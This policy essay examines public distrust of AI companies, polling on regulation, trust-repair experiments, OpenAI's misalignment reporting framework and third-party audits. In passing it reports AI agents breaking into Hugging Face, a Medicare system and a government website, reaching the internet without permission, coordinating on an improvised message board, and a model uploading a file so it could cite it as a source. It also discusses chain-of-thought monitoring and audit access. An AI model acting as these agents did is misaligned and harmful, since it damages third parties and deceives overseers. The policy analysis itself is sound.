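Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many people in the industry sincerely fear the risks, but he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for slower progress just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, were undercutting them. She attributes the calls to both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

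Mixed motives are a reason to read each proposal closely, but not to reject it. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a tougher version would not have to burden small rivals. A duty to tell victims about break-ins would burden OpenAI more than a competitor whose agents had never committed one. A ban on downloadable models would suit OpenAI and Anthropic much better, because it would remove their cheapest competitors while leaving their own products on sale.

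## How does the public respond?

Most Americans distrust the companies that develop AI and want the government to regulate them. They already held these views in July 2023, when the companies made their first promises at the White House, so broken promises can't be the original cause. Concern about AI grew in the autumn of 2026, after a series of late disclosures, but no published survey appears to isolate the effect of such disclosures. Many people who say they distrust AI companies also keep using their products.

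Pollsters ask separately about trust in AI companies and support for regulation, since a person can distrust a company without wanting a law. People may also support regulation without having heard of any breach, although commentators often treat both opinions as reactions to the latest one.

### Trust in the companies

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Another 21 per cent had some trust, and 3 per cent had a lot. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey that found distrust of large technology companies among supporters of both parties.

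The public already felt this distrust when the companies made their promises. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82 per cent of 1,001 people surveyed by YouGov between 18 and 21 July 2023 said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The survey ended on the day that seven companies announced the White House commitments. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. Quinnipiac's lower figure of 74 per cent does not necessarily mean that trust has risen since then, because Quinnipiac asked about trust in general and the earlier poll asked about trust to regulate.

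None of these questions mentions a promise. On 13 November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies", again without saying what they might be trusted to do. Demand Progress, a campaign group, came closer to asking about a promise in its *National AI Toplines* (2025), which asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety", and most did not. But on Hawley's account of trust, people distrust a company to keep a commitment only if they believe it has made one, and few people are likely to know what the companies agreed to in Seoul.

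People who say they distrust AI companies may be thinking of something other than broken promises. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May why the companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities mentioned scientific advances or making everyday tasks simpler. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI would have little reason to trust these companies more for publishing every model card on time.

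A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, dealt more directly with safety. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm. This is a judgement of how much the companies have done, not of their honesty. A company could keep every promise and still deserve the criticism if its promises were too weak.

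Australians are no more trusting of AI companies. Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it* reports a survey by the country's privacy regulator, released in May 2026, in which 4 per cent of respondents considered AI companies trustworthy and 3 per cent said the same of social media companies. The article also covers a Roy Morgan poll of 17,310 people, in which OpenAI fell seven places to become the 19th least trusted company in Australia. Google was 15th, but Roy Morgan said people had long distrusted it over privacy, so its position probably has little to do with the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

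### Support for regulation

In the same September Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. The question usefully included a drawback, but it did not specify who would set the standards or check that companies met them, so people with very different policies in mind could all say yes.

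Support is lower when pollsters ask about regulation as such. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Among Democrats, 74 per cent wanted more, as did 61 per cent of Republicans. An Associated Press-NORC poll that month, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

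In the best international study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", and found strong support in all seven countries. People who trusted technology firms were about as likely to agree as people who did not, which offers little support for the idea that people want regulation because they distrust the companies. Those who saw AI as a serious risk, or knew more about it, were more likely to agree.

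Distrust could still matter indirectly. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the effects of trust and perceived risk together. If distrusting a company makes people think its technology is more dangerous, and therefore want regulation, this would appear in the results as an effect of perceived risk.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment on what kind of regulation people prefer. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they were national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

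People cared most about safety, choosing proposals aimed at it about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms to write the rules, but by only about 3 points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When people rated the proposals one by one, even those that left rule-making to firms scored above the midpoint of the scale on average. The public in these countries seems to care more about the purpose of the rules than about who writes them, and does not reject self-regulation outright.

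Americans who want regulation do not necessarily trust the government to provide it. In the CBS News poll, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 5 October, in which 57 per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all. The White House Accord, signed the week before, does not seem to have reassured them. By November, 56 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26 per cent approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

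This may be why so many people favour outsiders. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside both government and industry got 48 per cent, and a new federal agency like the one that approves medicines got 33 per cent. AI companies and an international body, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21 per cent, while 17 per cent of respondents trusted none of the options. But independent experts cannot fine a company or stop a release, so a government that followed this preference would still have to decide what happens when the experts find a breach.

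### Before and after the disclosures of 2026

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In September journalists revealed the German wiki incident and Google's hacks, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach on the 24th. If these events changed people's minds, the change should show up in the answers to questions pollsters asked both before and after.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
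|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
| The US should have more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
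| AI is one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on (Navigator) | 11% in August 2026 | 21% in October 2026 |

The first three results barely changed. The rise from 36 to 39 per cent set a record for that question, which Reuters/Ipsos had asked since March, but it could easily be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points (3 multiplied by the square root of 2).

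The share of Americans who see AI as a political priority rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. People's opinions of AI may have stayed much the same while the news made those opinions matter more to them. A voter who had always thought AI was dangerous might start asking candidates about it after hearing that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

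But the late disclosures were only part of the news that autumn. A researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of that call. Candidates in the November elections were arguing about data centres. The September poll ended four days before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, so it can't have measured any reaction to that case. The August figures are an imperfect baseline because people had already heard about Hugging Face.

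Public opinion had also been shifting before the incidents. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 74 per cent of people in Quinnipiac's March poll thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less positive after improving for two years. Young adults had become especially sceptical, including about AI's effect on jobs.

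The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has better data on change, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults questioned in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part both times. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Opposition to building data centres in respondents' own area rose significantly, from 49 to 61 per cent. People can evidently change their minds about AI within four months, but they did so about data centres, which might affect their electricity bills and the view from their homes. The second round ended on 19 July, so it does not capture any reaction to the September disclosures.

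In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own; 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. The share choosing agents is modest after a summer of stories about rogue agents. The question did not measure how people felt about the companies' delays, but the method used in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) could help. The firm recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions about AI aloud in March and April, which let them bring up whatever stories they liked. Repeating the exercise would show how many people mention the hacks without prompting, and whether they complain about the break-in or the silence afterwards.

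Surveys from Australia, where a reaction would be most expected, have the same problem. JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, but it interviewed them in August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* shows that distrust of OpenAI was already growing in the June quarter. If OpenAI falls further in later rankings, the breach may have contributed, but the earlier trend could also explain the fall.

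### What experiments show

Experiments can separate the effects of causes that appear together in the news. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers, so any large difference must come from the information. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI companies' promises, but political scientists have run several on the environment.

The best-known study of whether voluntary action by companies weakens the demand for law is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. Its experiments presented US voters, activists and government officials with companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured whether they still wanted the government to impose stricter rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough regulation. The effect was strongest when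 every company in the industry joined.

This is direct evidence that voluntary commitments can delay legislation, a claim that otherwise rests on guesswork. It also suggests that a company gains politically as soon as it makes a promise, before anyone can know whether the company will keep it. The result for officials matters particularly because they decide what to propose and might be expected to recognise a weak programme more easily than voters.

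The effect may be smaller for AI, because no AI commitment has included the whole industry. American support for more regulation also rose between December 2025 and October 2026, even though the companies made new promises during that time. Support might have risen faster without those promises, but an ordinary poll cannot test that.

Dana and Nadler (2019) found the opposite effect in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and keeping hens out of cages. When companies announced changes of this kind, public support for making the practice compulsory could increase. A company that changes its conduct may persuade people that the problem is real and the solution affordable. AI companies' safety frameworks might have worked in the same way, by convincing the public that frontier models were dangerous enough to need them.

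The closest thing to a test of how the public responds to a broken promise is *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), which surveyed 2,112 Swiss people of voting age in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary measures by either supermarkets, which were cutting plastic packaging, or car importers, which were promoting electric cars. A further group read the same claims and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing (making themselves look greener than they were). The supermarket version of the article said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones.

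The accusation changed what people thought of the companies. Those who read it believed less strongly that the voluntary measures worked, scoring 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read the neutral text. They also became more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. Yet their support for legislation hardly changed. They favoured compulsory public reports 0.16 points more than people who had read only the companies' claims, but this difference was only weakly significant. They were no more favourable to strict limits on the products.

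In Switzerland, reading about the voluntary measures had not significantly reduced average support for law, so the accusation had little lost support to restore. The Swiss results therefore don't quite support the conclusion, suggested by comparison with the American results, that companies benefit because a promise reduces demand for law and exposing it as hollow doesn't bring that demand back. Kolcava also suggests that support for regulating plastic was already so high that it had little room to grow. The same could be true of AI safety standards, which 86 per cent of Americans support.

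The accusation had more effect on people on the political right and people who cared less about the environment, both of whom started out less keen on regulation. If AI is similar, a publicised breach would increase support for regulation most among people who had been content to leave the companies alone. The comparison is also uncertain because the companies in the Swiss article were accused of exaggerating, and people might react more strongly to a broken promise or a hidden accident.

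A simple experiment could test how the public responds to late disclosure. One group would read that an AI agent had entered a government website and that its developer had told the government the next day. A second group would read the same story with a delay of twelve weeks, and a third would read nothing about an incident. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the delay, and comparing the first with the third would show the effect of a promptly reported incident. Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say how much public anger a company avoids by reporting an incident quickly.

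### Using AI without trusting its makers

The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that more Americans were using AI than a year earlier, but their trust in it had not grown. In the poll, 21 per cent said people could trust the information AI produces almost all or most of the time, compared with 22 per cent in April 2025. Information Age reports that 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT. The 4 per cent of Australians who think AI companies deserve trust would amount to about 1.1 million people in a population of roughly 28 million. Even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would make up only about one in ten of its Australian users.

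In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, however, the share of Americans who used AI almost every day fell from 22 per cent in the spring to 16 per cent in the summer, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Summer holidays may explain some of the decline, since many people use AI for work or study. The decline doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's result, because use could have risen over the year to March and fallen afterwards. The September disclosures can't have caused the decline, because they came after it.

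Among Americans who used AI many times a month or almost daily, 63 per cent told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate it. These users make up about a third of adults, so roughly one adult in five both uses AI often and thinks the government should have done more. This counts against one explanation for the gap between trust and use, which is that people don't much care what the companies do and tell pollsters they are worried only because they were asked.

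Dependence is a better explanation for some people. An employee whose firm has built its work around a chatbot can't easily stop using it, and someone who distrusts the leaders of all AI companies gains nothing by switching from one to another. Like the shoppers in Baier's example, they have nowhere else to go. Michele Levine, Roy Morgan's chief executive, said that distrust "doesn't mean everyone stops using Google tomorrow" but makes a brand more vulnerable when alternatives appear. The fall in the Annenberg figures suggests that a fair number of people can cut back when they want to, but none of these surveys included a question about whether respondents could manage without AI.

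The most convincing explanation is O'Neill's point that nobody can opt out of a public harm, so using a product is poor evidence of trusting its maker. A person can have a chatbot shorten an email and check the result without trusting the company's safety report. Closing an account would not stop rogue agents, so a worried user has more reason to ask for a law than to quit.

Losing customers is one of the penalties that might keep a company to its word. If customers stay after a breach, the company loses little unless voters press politicians to act. In October 2026, 21 per cent of Americans named AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with. That share had tripled in ten months but was still well below the 61 per cent who named the cost of living.

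## Can trust be rebuilt, or must outside checks replace it?

A company can win back some trust by behaving well for long enough, but laboratory evidence suggests that people who think it deceived them will never trust it fully again. Outside checks reduce how much governments and the public have to take on trust, but they don't eliminate the need for trust, because checkers depend on the company for much of their information and people still have to trust the checkers.

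### Experiments on broken trust

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to assess a candidate for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier post. Some participants heard that the candidate hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, and others that the candidate had knowingly broken the rules to please a client, a failure of integrity. The candidate then either apologised or denied responsibility.

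An apology repaired more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial repaired more when the accusation concerned integrity. The usual explanation is that people draw different conclusions from the two kinds of failure. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage, and promising to learn from it helps somewhat. But most people assume that an honest accountant would never cheat for a client, so admitting to cheating even once marks someone as dishonest.

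In a second study, Kim and colleagues told participants afterwards whether the candidate was guilty. Trust recovered better when a guilty candidate had apologised and when an innocent one had denied the charge. Denial is therefore risky for a guilty person, because it helps only if the truth stays hidden.

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, compared declining to comment with apology and denial. After a failure of integrity, silence did about as badly as an apology because it left the question of guilt open. After a failure of competence, it did about as badly as a denial because it gave no sign that the person would improve.

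Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, studied behaviour instead of opinions. Participants played a game for money over several rounds. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Money that was passed tripled to $18, and the partner could send back half or keep everything. The researchers controlled the partner's moves, so that the partner kept the money at first and later reliably returned half. The partner also sent some participants false assurances, an apology, or a promise to behave better.

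In an experiment, participants who had only lost money trusted their partner again after a run of fair rounds, and did so sooner if the partner promised to change. Those who had lost the same money and also been lied to never fully trusted the partner again, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of fair rounds. The lie also made the later promise less effective. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, compares the two situations to a friend who forgets to return your rented DVD and a friend who says he returned it when he hasn't.

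### From the laboratory to a company

The effects are unlikely to be exactly the same size for companies. The candidate and the partner were individuals, whereas a company has thousands of employees, most of whom had nothing to do with any given failure, and it can dismiss the people responsible. Officials also deal with a company for years and have lawyers and technical advisers, while the participants made up their minds within a session.

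There is some evidence that denial can repair trust in a company better than an apology. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) told participants about a company accused of corruption, and found that denial worked better even when the evidence of guilt was strong. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether this could happen after a failure of integrity. The result is uncomfortable because it means that a guilty company may do better by lying. It also shows the limits of these experiments as advice to governments. They measure how much people trust a company, whereas O'Neill would ask whether it deserves their trust, and an official learns very little about that from a firm denial.

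Kim and colleagues told their participants which kind of failure had occurred, but a real company can try to choose how its failure is described. OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare breach was mainly a failure of competence if its executives didn't know about the breach, and a failure of integrity if they did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Sam Altman told the Australian prime minister that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". That may well be true, but a company would prefer this explanation in either case, since people forgive incompetence more easily than a lack of integrity.

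In the game, good conduct repaired trust when the other player could see it. Participants learned at the end of every round whether the other player had returned the money. The public can't watch an AI company monitor its agents or decide whether to warn a victim, so years of good conduct may do nothing to rebuild trust unless someone outside the company can observe it.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

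OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework, published on 16 September 2026, is meant to make some of that conduct visible. Misalignment here means model behaviour that goes against the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. After an employee flags a case, investigators work out what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

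| Track | Cases | Target for publication | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days | A brief check of the facts |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days | Finding out what the model did |
| Slow track | Complex cases, including those that affect third parties | No fixed date, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" | Deeper inquiry, a wider safety review and warning those affected |

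The targets improve on what OpenAI did before. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the most recent of the six cases in the first batch was discovered on 9 August, 38 days before publication. OpenAI had discovered at least three of the others on 25 May, 114 days before publication. Outsiders can now compare later reports with those delays.

The targets don't help with behaviour that OpenAI hasn't noticed. In one of the six cases, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI seems to have discovered this only the following May.

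As Hashim complained, the first batch left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware suggests that the breach was on the slow track because it affected a third party, and that the six published cases came from the faster tracks. This explanation fits OpenAI's statement, in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen into the category for complex investigations involving third parties.

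The omission may therefore have followed OpenAI's rules, but it exposes a weakness in them. The rules set deadlines mostly for cases in which nobody outside the company suffered, and set none for cases with victims. If OpenAI had counted its 12-day target from 12 August, by which time it had documented the Medicare breach, it would have published a report by 28 August, before Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

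Publicizing an unrepaired flaw can draw attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay warning the affected system's owner. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly warn the owner at once and hold back publication, often for 90 days, to leave time for a repair. OpenAI could keep its slow track for publication and still promise to warn owners within a day or two.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how complete the reports are. OpenAI said that the first six were not a comprehensive account and did not reflect the full range or severity of the cases the framework covers. It was meanwhile notifying third parties about its agents' activity on their sites, and MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that it will generally withhold their names where necessary to protect them. Withholding names is reasonable,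 but OpenAI could still publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it put on each track and how long victims waited for a warning. Without these totals, outsiders cannot tell whether a month with few published cases reflects better models or less reporting.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) before OpenAI released its framework that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing transparency laws would be a more durable solution. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI does not present the framework as final and hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, according to the same article. A shared standard would remove OpenAI's excuse that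 nobody had told developers what to report, and would make the companies' delays comparable.

### Apologies are cheap

Any company can easily promise better reports, so outsiders learn more from steps that a careless company would be unwilling to copy. Suppose a company gains 10 from regaining the public's trust and loses 1 by apologising. Careful and careless companies will both apologise, so an apology doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. Now suppose a company can open its records to an outside reviewer. A careful company loses 4 in staff time and secrecy by doing this. A careless company loses the same 4 and expects to lose another 15 because of what the reviewer will find. Only the careful company gains overall, so opening the records is evidence that a company is careful.

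By this test, OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is useful but imperfect evidence. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue the company gave up, because they don't know how good the model was or how soon OpenAI expected to have a replacement.

OpenAI made other sacrifices after the attack on Hugging Face. The company reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. The model had never been for sale, so locking it away hindered research without reducing sales, but the delay could have helped competitors. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought this helped explain the company's forceful reaction. A developer that finds its new model dangerous to train has a practical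 reason to slow down, whether or not it wants to make amends.

One admission in OpenAI's account is better evidence of candour. The company disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by publishing a missed warning, and it could expect lawyers and legislators to use the admission against it.

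### What an outside evaluator needs

The idea of replacing a company's assurances with evidence predates the White House commitments. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that general principles were not enough, and that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. Outsiders can test the claim that "an outside team tested this version for two weeks before release", but not the claim that "we take safety seriously". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed ten ways to support verifiable claims, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of incidents and secure hardware.

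Evaluators need access to more than the finished product. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguished between what evaluators can learn by questioning a model and by examining its inner workings. Evaluators can use the weights to look for hidden behaviour directly, or to retrain the model and see what it could do for a determined attacker. They can also use the developer's documents and training data to check whether the developer has described the model accurately. Evaluators who can only ask questions may miss a fault because they never asked the question that would have revealed it.

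Even good access may become less useful as models change. Developers and evaluators often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to look for signs of misbehaviour. Fortune reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much this text could reveal about Astra. An evaluator who can read all of Astra's reasoning might therefore learn less than one who read an older model's.

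Control over the scope of a review can matter as much as access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own technical report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's timeline runs from the first message on the agents' board, on 12 May, to its public disclosure on 21 July, so the outside review covered seven of 71 days. Many of the key events happened that week, and METR and Redwood were mainly studying why the models behaved as they did. Still, the review left out the events that bear most on whether to trust OpenAI: the missed warning in May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster and the company's decisions about disclosure.

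Evaluators also need the right to publish and a standard for passing, because without a standard they can't report that a company failed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and released their results in parallel. Rivals make knowledgeable evaluators, and neither company has an interest in flattering the other, though each might go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. They also tested models that were already public, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release.

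Brundage returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with a large group of colleagues after leaving OpenAI. The paper defines an audit as a process in which a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims, and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes a scale of assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take some of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The scale is useful because the public can learn very little from the word "audit" alone about how thorough the check was.

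### Who chooses the auditor?

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to have their pollution audited every year, but each factory hired its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher.

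The researchers then changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories in this group cut their pollution.

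The Gujarat results are a warning to legislators as well as companies. The law already required the original audits, but auditors didn't report honestly while factories could choose who audited them. Illinois's audit law also lets companies choose their auditors.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's investigation, 2026 | OpenAI | Events in one week that OpenAI selected | Everyone |
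| Audits under the White House Accord | The company | The company's internal controls, with no common method | A committee of the company's board |
| Audits under Illinois's law, from 2028 | The company | Internal controls and compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure | The authorities and the public, with redactions |
| Gujarat's audits after the change | The researchers, at random | Emissions, against a legal limit | The regulator |

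People who work with AI systems also worry about depending on other firms' assurances. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose companies used AI in their main business. Ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign it off. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so these numbers can't show how common such pressure is. Still, people in very different jobs complained about having to rely on blind faith.

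Copying the Gujarat system for frontier AI would be difficult. Anyone with the right equipment can measure chimney emissions, but few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model for deception or help with weapons. With so few qualified evaluators, random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three groups, some of which had worked for the company before. A specialist group's concern for its reputation may also keep it more honest than a laboratory that competes for routine work. Legislators could start with the parts that need the fewest experts, by requiring companies to pay into a common fund and letting a public body choose the auditor.

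### The proposal for a verified slowdown

Some legislators want outsiders to verify how fast companies develop new models as well as how safely they run them. On 4 September 2026 Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the main lawmakers behind the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, called on the leading companies to agree on a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, the companies would negotiate the framework together and third parties would verify it, to slow development until safety research catches up. The lawmakers told the companies that they did not see it as "a replacement for robust actions" by governments, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. They expected the technology to move faster than legislation.

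A joint agreement would answer Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause, since no company would have to stop alone. But each company would also need to know that the others had really slowed down. Suppose a company gains 3 if everyone slows down, 4 if it secretly races ahead while the others slow down, and 1 if everyone races. Without checks, it gains more by cheating. If verifiers catch the cheating with probability p, and the others then start racing too, the company's expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, which is no more than 3 if p is at least one in three. Fairly modest verification could therefore be enough in this example, without fines or goodwill. In reality, verifiers might catch a company only after it had gained a lasting lead, in which case the chance of detection would have to be higher.

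The obvious thing for verifiers to measure is the computing power a company uses for training. But Ansari notes that developers can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, for example to let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24. A company could therefore stay within a training limit and still build more capable systems, unless verifiers also measured the computing power its models used after training. Ansari found no adequate way to monitor models run by a technically advanced government that wanted to cheat, so extending the agreement to state-backed developers would be even harder.

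The proposal also depends on nearly everyone joining. About a week after the lawmakers wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own three-step plan to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for continuing to move fast. At a conference that week, Altman criticised companies for saying "we will only slow down if" others do, according to Financial Express. His criticism is fair for ordinary precautions, which a company can take alone, but less so for a costly slowdown, which a company may agree to only if others take part. Competition law could be another obstacle, since authorities are usually suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products, and state legislators can't exempt companies from federal rules.

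### Objections to outside checks

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort instead of knowledge. A large organisation is too complicated for auditors to examine everything, so they examine its own systems of control. Managers respond by creating records that auditors can check easily, and may neglect work that leaves no such records. O'Neill similarly argued in her Reith Lectures that detailed controls can distract professionals from doing their work well. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which people have some freedom to govern themselves and independent, knowledgeable judges assess their work as a whole.

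Power's criticism applies directly to the White House Accord, whose auditors assess companies' internal controls. An AI company could have an excellent procedure for reporting incidents and still have agents breaking into websites. Auditors should therefore test the results as well. They could plant a simulated intrusion in the company's logs and see whether staff notice it, or pick 20 agent runs at random and read them in full. These tests require more skill than checking procedures, which supports O'Neill's view that good accountability depends on informed judgement.

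Control may also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one player had 120 points and could give some to another, who received double the amount. The second player could set a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game, or leave the first player free to choose. In the versions with a minimum of 5 or 10, first players gave less on average when the minimum was imposed. Many of those who gave less took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

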